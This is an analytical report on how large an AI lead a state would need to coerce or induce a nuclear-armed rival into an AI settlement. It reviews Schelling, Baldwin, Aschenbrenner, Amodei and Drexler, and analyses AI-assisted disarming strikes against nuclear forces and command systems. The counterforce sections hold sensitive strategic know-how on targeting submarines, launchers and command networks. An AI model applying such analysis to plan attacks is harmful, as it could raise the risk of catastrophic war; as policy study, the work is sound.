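# Forcing or Inducing a Rival to Settle: How Large an AI Lead Each Requires

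## What separates forcing a rival from inducing it?

A state that leads the world in artificial intelligence may want other powerful states to agree on how to develop advanced AI, how to limit it and who shares in it. A technical lead cannot by itself produce that agreement. In this report, such an agreement is called a settlement, the state ahead is the leader, and the nuclear-armed state whose agreement it seeks is the rival. The leader can try compellence or inducement. Compellence means using a threat to make another state do something, or stop something it is already doing. Inducement means winning its agreement by promising a benefit. Writers on AI strategy have proposed both, but they disagree about how large a lead each would require.

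Most of the vocabulary for this comparison dates from the Cold War, and much of it comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980), who first published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960 and *Arms and Influence* in 1966.

### Force, threats and promises

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force, which takes a thing, from coercion, which makes someone hand it over. An army that seizes a province needs only to be stronger than the army in its way, and the enemy's wishes hardly matter. Coercion works on those wishes by threatening pain that the victim can avoid by giving way, and it works best when the pain never has to be inflicted. Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the victim. A leader might destroy a rival's data centres by force, but it could not, by force alone, get the rival to admit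 inspectors or keep a ceiling on its AI development for ten years, because the rival's own officials would have to do those things.

Coercion takes two forms, depending on who has to move. Deterrence keeps another state from starting something, and compellence uses threats to make it act. The word "compellence" comes from Schelling, who explains the difference with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter. A driver parked across the road can wait, since a collision will happen only if somebody else drives into him. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to build up so much speed that he can no longer stop in time, and the other driver has to see that he can't.

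Schelling distinguishes warnings from threats. A warning may sound like a threat, but it only reports what the speaker would do anyway, as when a country announces that it will fight if invaded. A threat is to do something the threatener would rather not do when the moment comes, such as answering a small encroachment with massive retaliation. The threatener must therefore visibly commit itself beforehand, which a warning doesn't require. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay in the AI Prospects newsletter, borrows Schelling's term and suggests that a state in an AI race might rely on warnings instead of threats. Because the race puts every participant's survival at risk whatever anyone intends, pointing this out is both more believable and less provocative. That seems right, but a danger gives the rival a reason to settle only if settling would reduce it. A rival that expects to be just as exposed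 after signing can believe the warning and still refuse.

Unlike a successful threat, a successful promise has to be carried out, and by then the promiser may already have what it wanted and no longer have a reason to keep its word. Schelling points to the corporation's legal right to be sued, without which nobody would lend it money. States have no comparable court to submit to, so they fall back on devices such as hostages or exchange in small instalments.

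### Why compellence looks harder than deterrence

Strategists usually regard compelling a state as harder than deterring it, largely for reasons Schelling gave. A deterrer can make its threat and wait, because the other side must take the step that would trigger it. A compeller often has to begin the punishment and continue until the target gives in, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself endure for that long.

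Compellence also needs a deadline. Without one, the target can delay forever, but if the deadline is too short, the target can't comply in time. This is a problem for an AI settlement, because a leader would mostly want its rival to behave in certain ways for years. When compliance takes that long, Schelling says, the compeller needs to hold a pledge or a hostage, or have a form of pressure it can resume later.

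The target also has to know what to do. "Stop where you are" is clear, "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" could mean almost anything. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States wanted Soviet missiles off the island, knew that Moscow could remove them, and had a fair idea of how to check. Schelling suspects that when the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965, it was demanding a result, a weaker Vietcong insurgency in the South, without knowing how far the North could bring that about. A demand that a rival slow down its AI work looks more like the demand on North Vietnam, unless negotiators can tie it to something countable, such as chips or large data centres.

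Compliance with a compellent threat is also conspicuous. Soviet leaders could claim that they had never meant to attack Western Europe, and nobody could prove that NATO had stopped them, but they could not plausibly claim that they had been about to take their missiles out of Cuba anyway. The pressure that gives a government a reason to yield therefore also makes yielding harder, and in Schelling's account this can make a threat self-defeating.

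Last, the target must believe that the pressure will end if it complies, and that a second demand will not follow the first. A small game in Schelling's earlier book, with the players relabelled here as leader and rival, shows why this matters. Left alone, the rival defies the leader and scores 5. The leader threatens to punish defiance, which would cut the rival's score to 1. But if the rival complies and the leader is still free to choose, the leader does best by punishing anyway, and the rival scores 0. Since 1 is better than 0, the rival defies. The leader can make the threat work only by also making a binding promise to spare a rival that complies, giving up one point itself. The rival then complies, because doing so earns it 4.

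These arguments rest on cases and examples. Schelling does not count how many compellent threats worked and how many failed, and he warns against pressing the contrast between deterrence and compellence too far. The American blockade of Cuba served a compellent purpose but worked much like a deterrent, because once the ships were in place the navy could wait, and Soviet captains had to choose whether to sail on. With AI, whether a demand is closer to deterrence or compellence may depend largely on timing. Asking a rival not to begin building a system is close to deterrence, whereas asking it to abandon one already under way is compellence, with all the difficulties above.

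### Rewards, punishments and what they cost

In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), Baldwin complained that political scientists wrote about power as though it consisted mostly of punishment. His first correction was to define rewards and punishments relative to the target's baseline, meaning what the target expected for itself when the attempt to influence it began. Anything better than the baseline is a reward, and anything worse is a punishment. A $100 bonus, for example, is not a reward to someone who expected $200.

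Baldwin used the point against Schelling. Schelling had described hurting someone until he gives in as a compellent threat. Baldwin reads this as a punishment followed by an offer. The punishment lowers what the target expects, which makes the promise to stop look attractive. He compares this to offering to pull a thorn out of a man's foot, as opposed to threatening to stick one in.

The distinction affects how to count an AI leader's moves. Suppose the leader already bars its rival from buying advanced AI chips and offers to lift the ban. If the rival expected the ban to be permanent, the offer is a reward. If it expected the ban to lapse in a year, it gains only that year of access. If it expected the ban to lapse next week, a decision to extend it is a new punishment. Lifting the ban should not be counted twice, as both a reward and the end of a punishment.

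The other correction is that the side making a threat tends to lose most when it fails, while the side making a promise tends to lose most when it succeeds, a point Baldwin develops from Schelling. Suppose a leader always keeps its word, and would lose 50 by carrying out a threat and 5 by delivering on an offer. If the rival has a one-half chance of complying, the expected loss is 25 from the threat and 2.5 from the offer. The threat has the lower expected loss only when the leader is more than about 91 per cent sure that the rival will comply. Baldwin infers that states have most reason to use promises when success is unlikely, and that threats suit cases in which the target would probably have behaved as desired anyway. That would explain why deterrence is associated with threats, since most states, most of the time, were not about to attack. A great power is unlikely to accept limits on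 a strategic technology unprompted, so by this logic a leader seeking such limits has more reason to use offers.

The logic assumes that a threat does not become less believable as it grows, which Baldwin himself calls questionable in other contexts. Nuclear threats are the obvious exception. Offers have weaknesses too, because a state known for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents, and a rival might speed up its AI programme to be paid more for stopping. Baldwin gives offers a limited advantage in monitoring. A rival under threat has no reason to comply if it can avoid detection, while one that expects payment has some reason to show that it has complied, though it may also fake the evidence.

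Baldwin presents all this as hypotheses for others to test, and the testing has been uneven. According to *Identifying Positive Sanctions* (2024), scholars still pay less attention to rewards than to punitive economic sanctions, and this is at least as likely to be because punishments are easier to study as because states use them more. Anyone comparing the two therefore has less evidence about rewards.

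### When does the rival settle?

Schelling describes coercion as finding a bargain: the target must be better off complying than refusing, once it takes the penalty into account. An offer has to pass the same test, so a single inequality can cover threats, offers and mixtures of them. The rival settles when

s·b + (p − q)·h ≥ c

On the right, c is what the rival loses by complying. On the left, b is the value to the rival of what the leader offers, and s is the chance that the leader honours the offer. The threatened harm is h, which the rival faces with probability p after refusing and q after complying.

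A rival that complies can expect s·b − q·h − c, while one that refuses can expect −p·h. Complying is at least as good when the first expression is no smaller than the second, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality. Every quantity is the rival's own estimate, measured from its baseline on a common scale, and the rival's beliefs determine its choice even when they are wrong. The formula treats the rival as a single decision-maker that weighs a small chance of a large loss at its expected value, but real governments do not reliably act as one or weigh risks this way.

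The difference p − q reflects Schelling's point about assurance. If the rival expects the same treatment whether or not it gives in, then p equals q and the threat gives it no reason to give in, however severe the harm.

Suppose compliance itself would leave a rival 10 units worse off. The leader threatens a harm of 40 units, which the rival thinks it would suffer with probability 0.3 if it refused and 0.1 if it complied. Separately, the leader can offer a benefit of 12 units, which the rival thinks it would receive with probability 0.7.

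| Approach | Offer, s·b | Threat, (p − q)·h | Total | Against c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat alone | 0 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 8 | Refuses |
| Offer alone | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 | Refuses |
| Both together | 8.4 | 8 | 16.4 | Settles |

The leader could also make the threat sufficient by itself, without making it more frightening, by persuading the rival that it would be completely safe if it complied. q would then fall to zero, and the threat term would rise to 12.

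Adding a threat to an offer can help less than the table suggests, because the terms affect one another. Suppose the threat makes settling look like surrender, which raises c to 15, and convinces the rival that the leader is hostile, which lowers the rival's trust, s, to 0.5. The combined total is then 6 + 8 = 14, which is less than c, so the rival refuses a package it would have accepted if c and s had not changed.

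Elliott, comparing economic sanctions with economic promises, finds that both fail when the target's cost of compliance is too high, for example when complying would mean losing power or endangering national security. Complying with demands about advanced AI could well carry such a cost. The value of c may also be different for a country's leaders than for the country itself. Schelling observes that a ruling group can have everything to lose by yielding even when the nation would gain.

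### Retaliation, and two ways to measure a lead

For most of history, a state had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's people. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement. A country that is losing a war, or has lost it, can still devastate the winner if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Schelling illustrates the exception with two gunfighters. Each can certainly kill the other, but if one draws fast enough, only the slower man dies. The equivalent among states is a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

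A rival's second-strike capability does not change h, since the leader can still do enormous damage, but it lowers p. The rival knows that the leader would suffer terribly for carrying out the threat, so it doubts that the leader would do it.

A threat can still work when p is small. If the harm is 1,000, a difference of one percentage point between p and q contributes 10, which is enough to meet the cost in the example. Brinkmanship works this way. Schelling writes that nobody believes a man who says he will deliberately drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, but if he starts rocking the boat, the companion may take up the oars, because the boat could tip without anyone choosing it. The rival can raise the risk too, so success depends on the balance of resolve, meaning which side will run the greater risk of disaster to get its way. Better AI does not obviously give a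 state more resolve. A leader might also threaten lesser harms, such as economic ones, that it could inflict without inviting nuclear retaliation. For those threats, h is far smaller and p is larger.

How much a lead helps depends partly on how one measures it. A margin in time is the number of months the leader is ahead, and a margin in capability is how much more its systems can do. The same margin in time can correspond to different margins in capability. If some measure of AI performance doubles every four months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 2.8. If performance doubles only once a year, the factor is about 1.4.

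Threats and offers depend on these margins in different ways. To disarm a rival, the leader needs particular military capabilities now, such as the means to find and destroy missiles, and a lead of any number of months is insufficient if it doesn't provide them. An offer of technology depends more on catch-up time, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current level on its own. If access is worth 1 a month and the rival would otherwise wait twelve months, the offer is worth 12, as in the example. With a catch-up time of three months, the offer is worth only 3, so even a perfectly trustworthy leader could not use it to induce a settlement that leaves the rival 10 worse off. Time also limits threats, because a leader whose advantage will expire in six months cannot use it to enforce ten years of good behaviour.

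The claim to test is that forcing a nuclear-armed rival to settle takes close to a decisive strategic advantage, while inducing it to settle takes only a modest lead that the rival finds credible. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. In terms of the inequality, (p − q)·h stays below c until the leader can avoid almost all retaliation, while s·b can reach c well before then. Either half of the claim could be false. Brinkmanship or lesser harms might let a leader compel a rival with a small lead, and even a large lead might not induce a rival to settle if it doubts the leader's word or cannot bear the consequences of complying.

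## Who wants to bargain from an AI lead, and how large a lead do they ask for?

The best-known proposals for bargaining from an AI lead usually combine threats and offers, and they do not set a lower requirement for offers than for threats. Those that give a figure require a large lead for the two together.

### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer a deal

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States and its democratic allies should be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks it is fanciful to hope for a safety treaty before then, because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also believe that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would have a strong reason to race ahead in secret and to fear that the others were already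 doing so.

Aschenbrenner would instead have the United States build a "healthy lead" and use it to enforce safety norms on everyone else. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which, as he tells it, other countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power ultimately backed the rules. The United States would make China an offer only once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. It would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for limits on proliferation and common safety norms. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to agree because it would know it could not win. He also hopes the offer would prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western AI projects.

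He uses several figures for the lead, and they measure different things. He writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He puts that advantage at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The comparison depends on his expectation that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years becomes a gap of 20 or 30. If AI only doubled the normal pace, a three-year lead would amount to six years of ordinary progress, far less than the gap in the Gulf War.

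Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems improve their successors fast enough, because the leader might have far superhuman systems while its rival's are still roughly human-level. He believes this advantage would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent, which is a much stronger claim than saying it would win a conventional war.

His contrast between a two-year lead and a two-month lead is about safety. With two months, he argues, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months to check that it could control its systems.

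The deal takes the form of an inducement, but Beijing would accept it because refusing would be hopeless by then. In Baldwin's terms, the lead would already have lowered China's baseline. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore does not support the idea that a modest lead is enough for an offer. He rules out an earlier deal because he thinks a close race would make any agreement unstable.

### Amodei and Anthropic, from 2024 to 2026

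Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar mixture, which he called an "entente", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In the central passage, which *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". It would also offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for their support. Amodei likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they, too, were better off accepting the offer. The passage gives no figure for the lead.

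Countries would be supporting a strategy of promoting democracy, and Amodei also expected AI to help defeat censorship in autocracies. That would make the offer very hard for China's leaders to accept. Elliott found that promises fail when a government would lose power by complying, which applies directly here. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference avoids this difficulty if Beijing believes it.

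Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition similar to the entente in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and use export controls on AI hardware to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The coalition's leverage would come mainly from its control of the chip supply.

In *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argued that stricter policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and curb distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic expects such a lead to give the United States "significant leverage" to encourage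 Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

Here Anthropic plainly states that a longer lead improves America's bargaining position. But it doesn't show that 12 months would be enough, or that six would be too few. The range is what Anthropic thinks better controls could achieve, and the company doesn't connect it to what would change Beijing's mind. It also doesn't name terms on which the United States would relax the controls. If Beijing expects the controls to stay in place whatever it does, they give it no reason to settle.

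Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), came closer to setting terms. Members of a democratic coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also get trade benefits and mutual defence, and less naturally aligned countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. A rival that complied would therefore gain new benefits, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China's leaders would again be giving up a means of control at home. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, and expects the coalition to be well placed to contain any regimes that don't. He doesn't say how long a lead would bring them in, but he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

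By September 2026, Amodei also wanted the lead so that democracies could use it to slow down AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that AI was advancing faster than developers could make it safe. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Kumari's summary of the essay in *AI slow down* (2026), Chinese projects would overtake American companies that slowed down by more than their lead. Amodei believes that chip controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

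His conditions for an agreement with China concern cheating more than the size of the lead. Kumari reports that he wants either strong verification or an agreement narrow enough that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic has set a similar condition for any slowdown. In a passage included in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company writes that well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

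The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared in November, as Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to a hostile write-up, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with what he takes to be Amodei's view, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

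These writers want a lead for purposes that compete with one another. Each month the leader spends on safety shortens its lead over the rival by a month, and sharing technology shortens it too. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want one lead to provide military superiority, bargaining power and time for caution, but neither works out how much of the lead each purpose would use up.

### Drexler: warnings in place of threats

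Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, does not specify a lead. His *Coercive Cooperation* starts from a table of payoffs. Two states that cooperate on defensive security get +95 each. If one state dominates the other, the winner gets +100 and the loser −100. If both pursue domination, neither knows whether it will get +100 or −100.

Suppose, using Drexler's figures, that a state must choose between a settlement worth 95 and a race worth +100 if it wins and −100 if it loses. If its chance of winning is w, the race has an expected value of 100w − 100(1 − w). This exceeds 95 only when w is above 97.5 per cent, so the state should refuse to settle only if its chance of winning is higher than that.

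Drexler thinks states race anyway because they don't believe defensive stability is possible, they distrust one another, and their military institutions are organised around winning. He wants to overcome these obstacles with pressure, mostly warnings about the dangers of the race itself, along with ordinary diplomatic leverage. If a rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused it, the refusal would suggest hostile intent. The other side would then step up its military preparations, which Drexler regards as a natural response to the refusal, not a punishment for it. Either state can apply this pressure, so in principle the one that is behind could use it on the leader.

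Much of this depends on valuing a settlement at 95 when victory is worth 100. Drexler concedes that this small gap may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or of recovering "sacred national soil". If a settlement were worth only 20, a state would race whenever its odds of winning were better than 60 per cent. The rival would also have to accept that advanced AI can make defence stronger than attack, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

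Drexler's payoffs are also a problem for Aschenbrenner's deal. Aschenbrenner would have the United States make the offer once its victory was clear, but if it were certain of winning, it would get 100 by carrying on and 95 by settling. It would need some other reason to make the offer, such as the fear of sabotage that Aschenbrenner mentions.

A formal model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, gives some support for using warnings. In one case, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. As a practical step in the same direction, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint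 guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

### Is the present lead worth anything?

The current US lead in models is much smaller than the lead Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts China about six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not closely follow American labs. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is roughly two to four times the current lead.

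The American lead may be better measured in computing power than in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) accepts that the United States is only a few months ahead in research, but estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or the armed forces. Parrack argues that this advantage gives the United States room to slow its research, but he doesn't claim that it would let the country dictate terms.

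Critics doubt that a small lead gives a state much power over others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether even the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. These objections weaken the case for threats more than the case for offers, because six months of extra progress might not win a war, but a rival could still want the technology six months sooner.

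The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the whole approach. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he says the entente is against American national security interests and reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". If Beijing also sees it that way, accepting the benefits on offer will look like surrender.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Qian concludes that the policies on offer implicitly treat a larger lead as always better. Amodei's September essay, which Qian quotes, likewise calls for a lead "as large as possible". A government following this advice has no obvious point at which to stop extending its lead and start negotiating.

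Of the proposals below, only Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's specify the size of the desired lead in months or years. Amodei's June essay uses a three-year gap to illustrate what a lead could mean in war, but he does not present it as a target.

| Proposal | Pressure on the rival | Offer to the rival | Lead the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Certain defeat in the race; norms backed by military power | Non-interference; peaceful benefits of superintelligence | About two years, with the offer made once victory is clear |
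| Amodei's entente (2024) | Military superiority; isolation | A share in AI's benefits | No figure |
| *Coercive Cooperation* | Warnings about the race; diplomatic leverage | Mutual defensive security | No figure |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Tighter controls on chips and model access | Cooperation, on terms not stated | 12 to 24 months |
| Amodei (June 2026) | Exclusion from the chip supply | Chips, trade benefits and mutual defence for members | No figure |
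| Amodei (September 2026) | Tighter chip controls | Mutual limits, from a bioweapons ban to a full pause | "As large as possible" |

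## How far ahead must a state be to disarm a nuclear rival?

Many strategists think a leading state could force major terms on a nuclear power only if it could first take away its rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon sets out the reasoning in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war even if it cared less about the prize. When two states can destroy each other's cities, the weaker one can still resort to brinkmanship even if it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet America's thousands of extra warheads have not noticeably helped it stop the Kim government from building its own.

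Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The loser might lose proxy wars and influence abroad, but it could still protect its own territory. The case for needing a disarming strike is therefore strongest when a demand affects something the rival regards as vital.

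### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a rival has N warheads and the attacker has a probability e of destroying or stopping each one. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the expected number of survivors is N(1 − e), and the chance that none survives is eᴺ. Against 600 warheads, an attack that is 99 per cent effective against each would leave six survivors on average and have only a 0.24 per cent chance of leaving none. For a 95 per cent chance of leaving none, the attack would have to be about 99.991 per cent effective against each warhead.

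The latest published estimate of China's arsenal, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, is about 620 warheads.

| Effectiveness per warhead | Expected survivors out of 620 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31 | Effectively zero |
| 99% | 6.2 | 0.20% |
| 99.9% | 0.62 | 54% |
| 99.992% | 0.05 | 95% |

Some of those weapons could not reach the United States. The accompanying table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, lists 409 warheads for intercontinental missiles and 72 for submarine-launched ones. Even against those 481 alone, a 99 per cent effective strike would have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all, and American allies and bases in Asia would remain exposed to the other weapons.

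The number of Chinese warheads is also uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of just over 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. A government planning an attack would presumably know more, but if its count were 1 per cent too low, it would fail to target six warheads, about as many as would survive a strike that was 99 per cent effective. American intelligence has made much larger errors. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

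The calculation's least realistic assumption is that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. China's six missile submarines carry 12 warheads each, so an attacker that sinks one submarine destroys 12 warheads. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, it has a 94 per cent chance of destroying all 72 warheads. If the warheads were 72 separate targets, each with a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, that chance would be 48 per cent. The expected number of surviving warheads is 0.72 in both cases, but an attacker that misses one submarine leaves 12 warheads, enough to devastate several cities.

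Errors with a common cause are a bigger problem for the attacker. One convincing type of decoy, or one fault in the software that combines sensor data, could leave many warheads intact. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this happening, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 per cent, even if its weapons otherwise never miss.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are generally the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and engineers design the boats to be quieter than the ocean around them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described to 80,000 Hours how AI might make them easier to find. Machine learning could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that human analysts would miss, while underwater drones kept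 watch. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even so, the Navy was never good enough at tracking them for a disarming strike.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the cost of searching for submarines has protected them more than the physical limits on detecting them. If AI made satellites and drones much cheaper, the leading state could deploy enough of them to search the oceans almost continuously.

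Studies of the sensors themselves give this less support. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement was incremental. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable now. Some others may already be vulnerable. Cote (2019) points out that how well a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where.

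China's submarines get some protection from generally operating close to home. Clark and Walton, writing for the Hudson Institute, report that America's adversaries have filled their home waters with sensors, backed by ships and aircraft, and that these defenses could stop US submarines from tracking theirs. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the sensing technologies that might expose missile submarines can also protect them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects these submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

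AI looks better suited to finding missile launchers on trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China has displayed its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training AI to recognize them. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker would have to search, and therefore strike, by orders of magnitude.

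But the defender can hide its trucks cheaply. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside him, lists netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) likewise argue that new technology in general could let a state track mobile forces persistently, but also offers new ways to deceive whoever is looking.

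### Disabling command and control

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help, and the hardest to assess from outside, because governments keep their command networks secret. Even a temporary disruption could give the attacker time to find and destroy more weapons, so its attacks would not all have to succeed at the same moment.

But states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that the country had been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that states could disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks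 more thoroughly than they do now, and that an attack on communications would have only temporary effects unless something else destroyed the weapons.

The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because the target might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model of the network built from whatever its spies had learned.

Some defences against a disarming strike would make everyone less safe by raising the risk of accidental war. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country afraid of losing its leaders might let more people authorise a launch, or set its weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to prevent it.

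China's precautions against unauthorised use may make it more dependent on its command system. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. They doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged leaders of the missile force, would normally hand the warheads over to that force. If so, China has to get more orders through before it can retaliate than it would if its missiles were already armed.

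### What missile defence adds

A missile defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the warheads that survived a disarming strike. In his longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale concludes that defence is what makes the plan viable. If a strike destroys 99 per cent of 620 warheads and a defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, together they eliminate 99.9 per cent, and the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 0.2 to 54 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the defence would have to stop about 99.2 per cent of the surviving warheads.

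The United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent. If six warheads survived and had no decoys, the defenders could fire seven interceptors at each and would have about a 98 per cent chance of stopping all six, assuming that each interceptor succeeded or failed independently. But if each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defenders could not tell apart from it, the 44 interceptors would face 60 objects, and the chance of stopping all six warheads would fall to about 0.4 per cent. AI might help pick out the decoys, but Winter-Levy notes that it would need reliable data on them, which a rival has strong reason to hide or falsify.

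Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it released its decoys, but at any given moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, puts the number needed to stop one North Korean missile reliably at more than 1,600. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors. At 1,600 per missile, they could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one region, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster than North Korea's. Such a system might therefore stop the remnants of a missile force, but not a few hundred missiles launched together.

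Even perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia seems to have developed partly because it worried about American missile defences.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

A government also has to believe that a disarming strike would work, and nobody can rehearse one. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds, because success would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that have never been tried together. Suppose advisers put the chance of success at 99 per cent, but the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that their model is badly wrong and the real figure is 50 per cent. The leader's overall estimate is then about 89 per cent.

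Lalwani asks Rodriguez, the interviewer, whether an American president would believe aides who told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty, and whether he would then launch hundreds of weapons or more on that basis. To be certain of the locations, the president would also have to be certain that the system had identified every decoy.

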